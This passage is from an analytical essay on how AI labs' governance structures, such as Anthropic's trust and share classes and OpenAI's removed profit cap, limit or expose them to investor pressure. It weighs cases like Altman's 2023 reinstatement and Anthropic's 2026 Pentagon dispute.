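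Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic issues Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters, to everyone on its staff except the co-founders. An employee who joins a competitor loses these shares, so Google couldn't collect votes by hiring Anthropic's researchers.

An outside investor would find it hard to get rid of Anthropic's trust, because it would have to win over both the founders and the staff. But relying on founders and staff to protect the trust also weakens it as a check on the founders. Employees work for the founders, and many own shares that would lose value if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to defend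 the trust, since many joined because of the company's mission, but this hasn't been tested.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will hold the general vote, and the trust will be the most powerful single party in the company. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only about a third of the directors will face election in any year, so someone who bought up Class A shares would need several years to replace all the directors those shares can elect. If the trust's share ended up with someone who didn't care about the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

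| Decision at Anthropic | Who decides | Role of Amazon and Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing three directors | Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| Electing four directors | The trust | None |
| Other matters put to all shareholders | Founder LLC, or Class A holders if the founders are deadlocked | None |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees | None |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together | None |
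| Worsening the rights of Class N shares | Normally needs the consent of Class N holders | Probably a veto |
| Daily management and strategy | Executives, under the board's supervision | Only through their contracts |

### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI first tried to restrain investors by capping their returns in 2019. Once a first-round investor had made 100 times its money, it would receive nothing from further gains, so it would have no financial reason to push OpenAI to earn more.

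But an investor that has made only 20 times its money still gains from every extra dollar, so it has as much reason to press for faster growth as it would without such a cap. OpenAI set lower multiples for later rounds, which investors were more likely to reach, but The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years.

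The cap also applied only to returns on the investment itself. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI through cloud sales, a share of revenue and products it built with OpenAI's models. A cap gives a strategic investor a reason to earn more in these other ways, which may interfere with the lab's business more than owning shares would.

OpenAI also warned investors, in the agreement that governed its for-profit subsidiary, to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might never make a profit and nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The warning could discourage investors who wanted a quick return, and it would help OpenAI defend itself if a disappointed investor sued. But it gave nobody the power to refuse an investor's demands, and Microsoft's shareholders probably did not think of $13 billion as a donation.

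OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, after pressure from investors. Its investors now own ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, along with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right is a much weaker version of the cap, because even if OpenAI became extremely successful, other shareholders would give up only part of their gains to the Foundation.

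### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The Foundation's main protection against investors is its power to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, elects four of seven directors. A Foundation committee also oversees safety and security and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. When directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

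Delaware's attorney general listed these conditions in October 2025 when she agreed not to oppose the restructuring. She and California's attorney general also supervise the Foundation as a charity, so they can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments. By contrast, nobody outside Google could enforce its promise to DeepMind about military use.

The Foundation may not be independent of the company it supervises. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the business's board. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on that board. Even after that change, most Foundation directors could be reviewing decisions they had made as members of the business's board.

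Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also owns shares. Its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's and, at a $1.25 trillion valuation, is worth well over $250 billion. The Foundation wants money for its charitable work, and delaying a model could lower the value of its stake. It therefore shares some financial interests with the investors it is supposed to restrain, though its directors can't keep the money for themselves.

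### Control by one founder

Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, and no foundation or trust chooses SpaceX's board. Reuters reported that SpaceX's June share sale concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's arrangement spreads it among seven people.

Control by one founder is just as effective against an unwelcome investor. A Gulf fund or a chip maker with shares in SpaceX can't outvote Musk, just as Amazon can't outvote Anthropic's founders. Sole control is also simpler, since one person can't deadlock and doesn't need employees' consent. But a partner who wants a concession only has to persuade Musk, and other shareholders have few ways to object if he agrees.

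Founder control also doesn't protect shareholders from the founder's conflicts of interest. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when one bought the other, so he was on both sides of the negotiation. At Anthropic, four directors whom the founders didn't choose would consider a similar deal and could still approve it, but someone would have to convince them first.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

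A private lab can turn down a buyer it dislikes, as Anthropic did with Saudi Arabia, and can negotiate with its investors over information, board seats and vetoes. A public company sells identical shares to buyers it doesn't choose and has to set the terms before the sale. That is why Anthropic created its founders' share immediately before the offering, while it could still do so without asking public shareholders.

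The listing reduced investors' formal power over Anthropic. Before it, owners of preferred shares, the kind venture funds usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. That director had more power under an earlier version of the charter, which required approval from either that director or 61% of the whole board for certain matters listed in a secret agreement. After the listing, the founders' majority fills the three seats that the trust doesn't.

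Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote, and that its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading.

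They may have accepted this partly because it has become normal. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, up from an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class fell 2.4 points behind. Extra votes for founders may not explain the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes, and their companies might have done better anyway.

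Limiting investors' influence can also let a founder ignore investors who are right. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue, Reuters reported.

A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. In Delaware, investors can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its stated purpose, but they normally need to own at least 2% of it, which for Anthropic would be about $22 billion of shares. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The suit could accuse directors of neglecting either safety or profit. Directors have wide discretion in balancing the two, so either kind of suit would be hard to win, but defending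 one takes time and may force the company to reveal internal documents.

The share price may be a stronger influence. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, so a long fall in the price would make it harder to retain staff and more expensive to raise money. The founders can outvote unhappy shareholders but can't stop them from selling, and Amazon could contribute to such a fall by selling its shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's structure.

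### What a partner can do without a vote

Anthropic's voting rules determine who runs the company, but a partner can still slow the delivery of chips, stop promoting Claude to its customers or refuse to invest again. Some contracts also let partners withhold promised money until Anthropic meets targets. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, though this isn't evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

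The listing did weaken one of these rights. Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards the $20 billion of conditional funding it had yet to provide, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards a $5 billion commitment tied to the delivery of its chips. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion immediately, without having to meet the earlier conditions. Already having the money protects Anthropic better than any voting rule if a partner changes its mind, but Anthropic can raise money this way only when investors are eager to buy.

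Distribution is harder to replace. Anthropic gets 44% of its revenue through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, or about $7.5 billion a quarter at its third-quarter rate of sales. Assuming a third of that comes through Amazon, Anthropic would have about $10 billion of annual revenue at risk if Amazon stopped selling Claude, although some customers would buy directly instead.

Amazon would also lose money if it reduced Anthropic's sales. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about 16 times its annual revenue. If Anthropic permanently lost $10 billion of annual sales and its value fell in proportion, it would be worth $160 billion less. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose about $23 billion, and its notes would lose value too. That gives Amazon a good reason not to cut Anthropic off completely, but a much weaker reason not to recommend another model to some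 customers, which would cost Amazon less and be hard for Anthropic to prove. Anthropic's warning about cloud companies' priorities also covers "competitors in which they have invested", and Amazon could favour OpenAI, in which it has a stake.

A supplier with a small stake has even less reason to hold back in a dispute. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, less than 1% of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay it in rent. If the two companies disagreed over that rent, Broadcom would care far more about the payments than about the share price. The founders and the trust can't vote to change the contracts that give Broadcom its rights as a landlord and lender.

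## How investors have affected labs' decisions

OpenAI's investors had no votes or board seats in November 2023. Yet five days after the board fired Sam Altman, it reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

It is hard to tell when investors without formal power have changed a lab's decision, because they are rarely the only people who wanted the outcome. Founders often want to grow quickly for their own reasons, and a lab with strong competitors would hurry even if its investors said nothing. A change of course soon after a lab raises money is therefore weak evidence that investors caused it. The best evidence is a contract that penalises the lab for choosing otherwise, or testimony from people who were there.

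### The five days after Altman's dismissal

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November without consulting Microsoft. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Satya Nadella testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors that weekend, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft began planning almost immediately to hire OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft. The next day most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter in which they threatened to follow them and said Microsoft had promised everyone a job. The board gave in late on Tuesday.

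The staff's threat to leave was probably the decisive pressure. The board could legally ignore Microsoft, but it couldn't run a frontier lab with the 70 or so people who hadn't signed. Yet the threat was believable largely because of Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's models and the computers to run them. Employees could move there together and continue their work, rather than scattering to different employers and leaving it behind, as employees who walk out usually do.

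Thrive Capital gave OpenAI's staff a financial reason to want Altman back. It was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the press reported at the time that the sale was in doubt without him. Thrive and other investors also pressed for his return, and Reuters reported that some were considering suing the board. Nobody knows how many employees signed the letter demanding his return because of the money, and how many signed out of loyalty to him or anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself.

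Witnesses differ on what Microsoft asked for. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", and that the board disagreed. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts could be true if he said he wanted Altman back but didn't insist on it. He also said he feared that employees would leave en masse, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI. So Microsoft had reason to offer them jobs even if it didn't care who ran OpenAI.

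Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff clearly changed the board's options, whatever Nadella intended. But the board might have given in even without the offer, because Google and others would also have been glad to hire OpenAI's researchers.

### Microsoft's say in the new board

There is better evidence that Microsoft deliberately influenced who replaced the directors. On the Monday of the crisis, Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). In the following days he exchanged messages with Altman about possible directors. GeekWire reported, based on the trial, that he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella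 had suggested, did in March 2024.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff described this as Nadella personally vetting and approving the nonprofit's directors while owing a duty to Microsoft's shareholders, according to California Insider. Nadella's answer was that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and the board could have ignored them. That is true as a matter of law. But the board had just learned what happened when it surprised its largest investor, and Nadella's objections protected Microsoft's business. (A director with ties to Google might also have been a risk for OpenAI, so the two companies' interests may have coincided here.)

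Some critics blame the old board more than the investors. In a Fortune (2026) interview about a paper on directors who guard a company's mission, Fried said the board had achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman is still in charge, while several leading researchers and the directors who worried most about safety have left. Fried's description of the result is fair, but it doesn't show that the directors' concerns were wrong. They had the legal power to fire the chief executive but no plan for keeping the staff and the computers if they did.

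### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

The contracts behind OpenAI's restructuring are the clearest evidence of investor pressure at any lab. In October 2024 Thrive led OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round, and The New York Times reported that the money would turn into debt if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Missing that deadline would have cost OpenAI more than it expected to lose in all of 2026.

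OpenAI met the deadline two months early, but on different terms from those it had first proposed. Its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The attorneys general had no money in OpenAI, but they were able to change the plan's most important term because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the conversion.

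SoftBank paid in full anyway. The investors had got ordinary shares with no limit on their value, which was probably what mattered most to them. Removing the limit was worth around $150 billion to Microsoft on paper, if a January 2023 memo to its board shows what the limit was. The memo, which Musk's lawyer showed to Nadella at the trial, projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. According to a footnote, that figure would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have brought it to about $132 billion by the end of 2026. Microsoft's stake was worth roughly $285 billion at OpenAI's November valuation.

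The conditions therefore explain the timing of the restructuring and the end of the profit cap fairly well. It is less clear that investors forced the conditions on OpenAI. Its leaders had discussed a for-profit structure since 2017, and they may have welcomed a deadline that gave everyone, including the attorneys general, a reason to avoid delay. The trial didn't settle this. The restructuring took place after Musk had sued, and the judge disallowed most questions about the attorneys general's part in it, as Courthouse News reported.

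### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to settle a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, but the company kept its restrictions. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military but didn't allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Talks failed in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using Claude.

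Amodei spoke to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told the company that they still supported it but wanted a solution. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

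Other investors disagreed with each other about the restrictions themselves. Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought America's adversaries would face far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain from the dispute, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Six people can't represent the roughly 270 investors Anthropic had by then, and the largest investors spoke mostly in private.

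Amazon's conduct shows how a strategic investor's other business can affect its support. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon sells cloud services to the government and had little to gain from a quarrel with it. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia sent Hegseth a letter of concern but avoided naming Anthropic. Investors' silence didn't always mean disapproval, since one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

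However, groups representing workers at the large investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

Anthropic softened its tone. Amodei apologised for a leaked memo that had called OpenAI's staff "gullible", and he offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as it needed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Investors had complained about diplomacy, so they may have contributed to this change. But the memo had also offended people who agreed with Anthropic, which was reason enough to apologise. Anthropic conceded nothing on the two restrictions, and it went to court over the designation.

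The refusal risked more than the Pentagon contract, which was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue. The designation threatened sales to every company that works for the military. Claude then became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $19 billion in early March, had more than tripled by the third quarter, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on either. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company was still fighting the designation in October, after winning in a district court in August and losing before a divided appeals panel in September.

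Some investors recognised that Amodei could concede little, because employees and customers had rallied to Anthropic over his stance. OpenAI's staff had similarly limited what its board could do. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording within hours of the talks collapsing. It later admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated some terms. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's investors asked for the deal, and the company may instead have seen a chance to take a competitor's customer.

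### Safety commitments after large funding rounds

In February 2026, the same month that it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic weakened a promise about its own research. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to the critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's valuation rose from around $4 billion at the time of the first policy to $380 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion.

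The timing looks bad, but no published document shows an investor asking for the change. Anthropic explained it by pointing to competitors. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) noted that the new policy said some safeguards might be impossible without collective action across the industry. If one lab stops while the others continue, it loses customers and the public may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. By the time of the change, a pause would cost more and might be closer.

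Investors could have contributed to that without asking for anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that capital "bets on speed" and keeps the labs from slowing down, because so much of it has already gone into data centres and long commitments. Anthropic's finances suggest this is too strong. It could cover its obligations for the following year about three times over with the cash and short-term investments it held in September and the $81.3 billion its November share sale initially raised, according to CBS News. It would also keep earning revenue from existing models while training was paused. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause training for a year, but probably not to lose its customers permanently. Its obligations grow after that, and a long pause would be much harder to pay for.

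In September 2026, Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier models. As a first step, he promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to do the same. But Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as making clear that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. On that reading, Anthropic kept the part of the plan that one lab could carry out with little sacrifice and made slowing down, which would require more, depend on its competitors.

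In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to that amount. Other teams wanted the same chips for products. Their demand may ultimately reflect investors' expectations, but the records don't show that an investor decided who got the chips.

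Competition can make a lab move faster even without pressure from investors. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Microsoft was already negotiating its $10 billion investment, but in this account Altman gave the order because of Anthropic's chatbot.

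### What Anthropic told shareholders about profit and safety

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some decisions may go against shareholders' financial interests. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors decide how much profit to give up for its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 offer to buy Twitter to explain what public benefit corporation status can do (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Musk bid so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. The status thus protects directors who want to turn down money, but doesn't require them to do so.

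The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors is supposed to apply that pressure. But Ortutay reported that the trust needs the consent of a board committee, which the founders probably control, to fill or empty one of its four seats. Gadinis doubted that the trustees could always remove a majority of the board if they disagreed with it.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline. It also describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and says it will fall behind its rivals if it fails at this. A shareholder could reasonably conclude from the filing that Anthropic plans to move quickly on work it considers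 dangerous.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst has already advised public investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The advice shows which effects of a safety decision investors will be measuring, though it isn't pressure to weaken the safeguards.

### The AI Now Institute's case against the labs' structures

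*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether a lab's legal form affects its conduct. Lévesque wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She compares Google, an ordinary company; OpenAI, which has changed form twice; and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with an added trust. The report concludes that despite these differences, all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because they need so much capital.

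OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's scaling policy both support her argument. The Pentagon dispute fits it less easily. Anthropic kept two restrictions despite a threat to its business, while Google agreed to all lawful use, though it had once promised DeepMind's founders not to give their technology to the military. Comparing two companies can't prove that structure made the difference, since Anthropic's founders may have cared more. But they could act on their views because no investor could outvote them.

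Arguing that the refusal was a financial decision because it was good for business makes Lévesque's claim nearly impossible to test, since any principled decision that doesn't ruin a company can look profitable afterwards. Following the market is also different from being controlled by investors, because a lab with no outside owners would still need customers and have competitors.

In *Coming Soon*, which announced the report, Lévesque (2026) expected stock market listings to weaken the labs' incentives to put their missions first, but also to give activist shareholders new ways to hold them to their promises. Gadinis similarly thinks the duty to disclose could matter as much as the rest of Anthropic's structure. Disclosure could give activists at Anthropic information and publicity, but the founders could still outvote them.

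### When a lab refused an investor

Refusals show what a lab was willing to give up to get its way. The table includes cases from earlier in the labs' histories, and one in which the refusal didn't last.

| Lab and year | What the investor wanted | What the lab did | What the refusal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2017–2018 | Musk wanted full control | Refused | Musk's future funding |
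| OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft and Thrive wanted Altman back | Refused, then agreed within days | Three directors' seats |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Microsoft had a claim to Windsurf's technology | Resisted sharing it | Probably the purchase of Windsurf |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Some investors wanted a settlement with the Pentagon | Kept its restrictions | Federal contracts and a long lawsuit |

Anthropic was in the best position of the four. It had just closed a $30 billion round, and its sales to businesses were growing quickly. OpenAI's board had legal control in 2023 but had to give in because it couldn't replace what it was about to lose. Anthropic's legal control would also be less useful if the company ever ran short of cash or its staff turned against the founders.

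### Does capital help a safety-minded lab?

Anthropic's defenders argue that taking investors' money gives it influence, because a lab that refuses the money falls behind, and governments and competitors can then ignore its views on safety. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a lab devoted to safety, said at the trial that without funding "there is no big computer", and compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat.

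Two events in 2026 support the argument. The Pentagon dispute became important partly because the government badly wanted Claude, whereas it could have replaced a weaker lab without attracting attention. In September, Amodei wrote an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman promised the same access for evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis approved of the direction. The same essay by a researcher at a small institute would hardly have got that response.

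But promises of access for evaluators require little of the labs, and none of the four has slowed down because of the exchange. *Two Anthropics* points out that the strategy requires Anthropic to stay competitive in a technology it calls dangerous. Speeding up the race may be worth it if the other labs copy Anthropic's safety practices, but if they copy only its products, Anthropic will have made the race faster without that benefit.

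The release of ChatGPT is evidence for the second possibility. Anthropic has said that it finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Its early backers, who included Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, apparently let it wait. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT anyway once it heard about Claude. Anthropic's investors had funded a lab that could restrain itself, but its progress alone made a competitor move faster.
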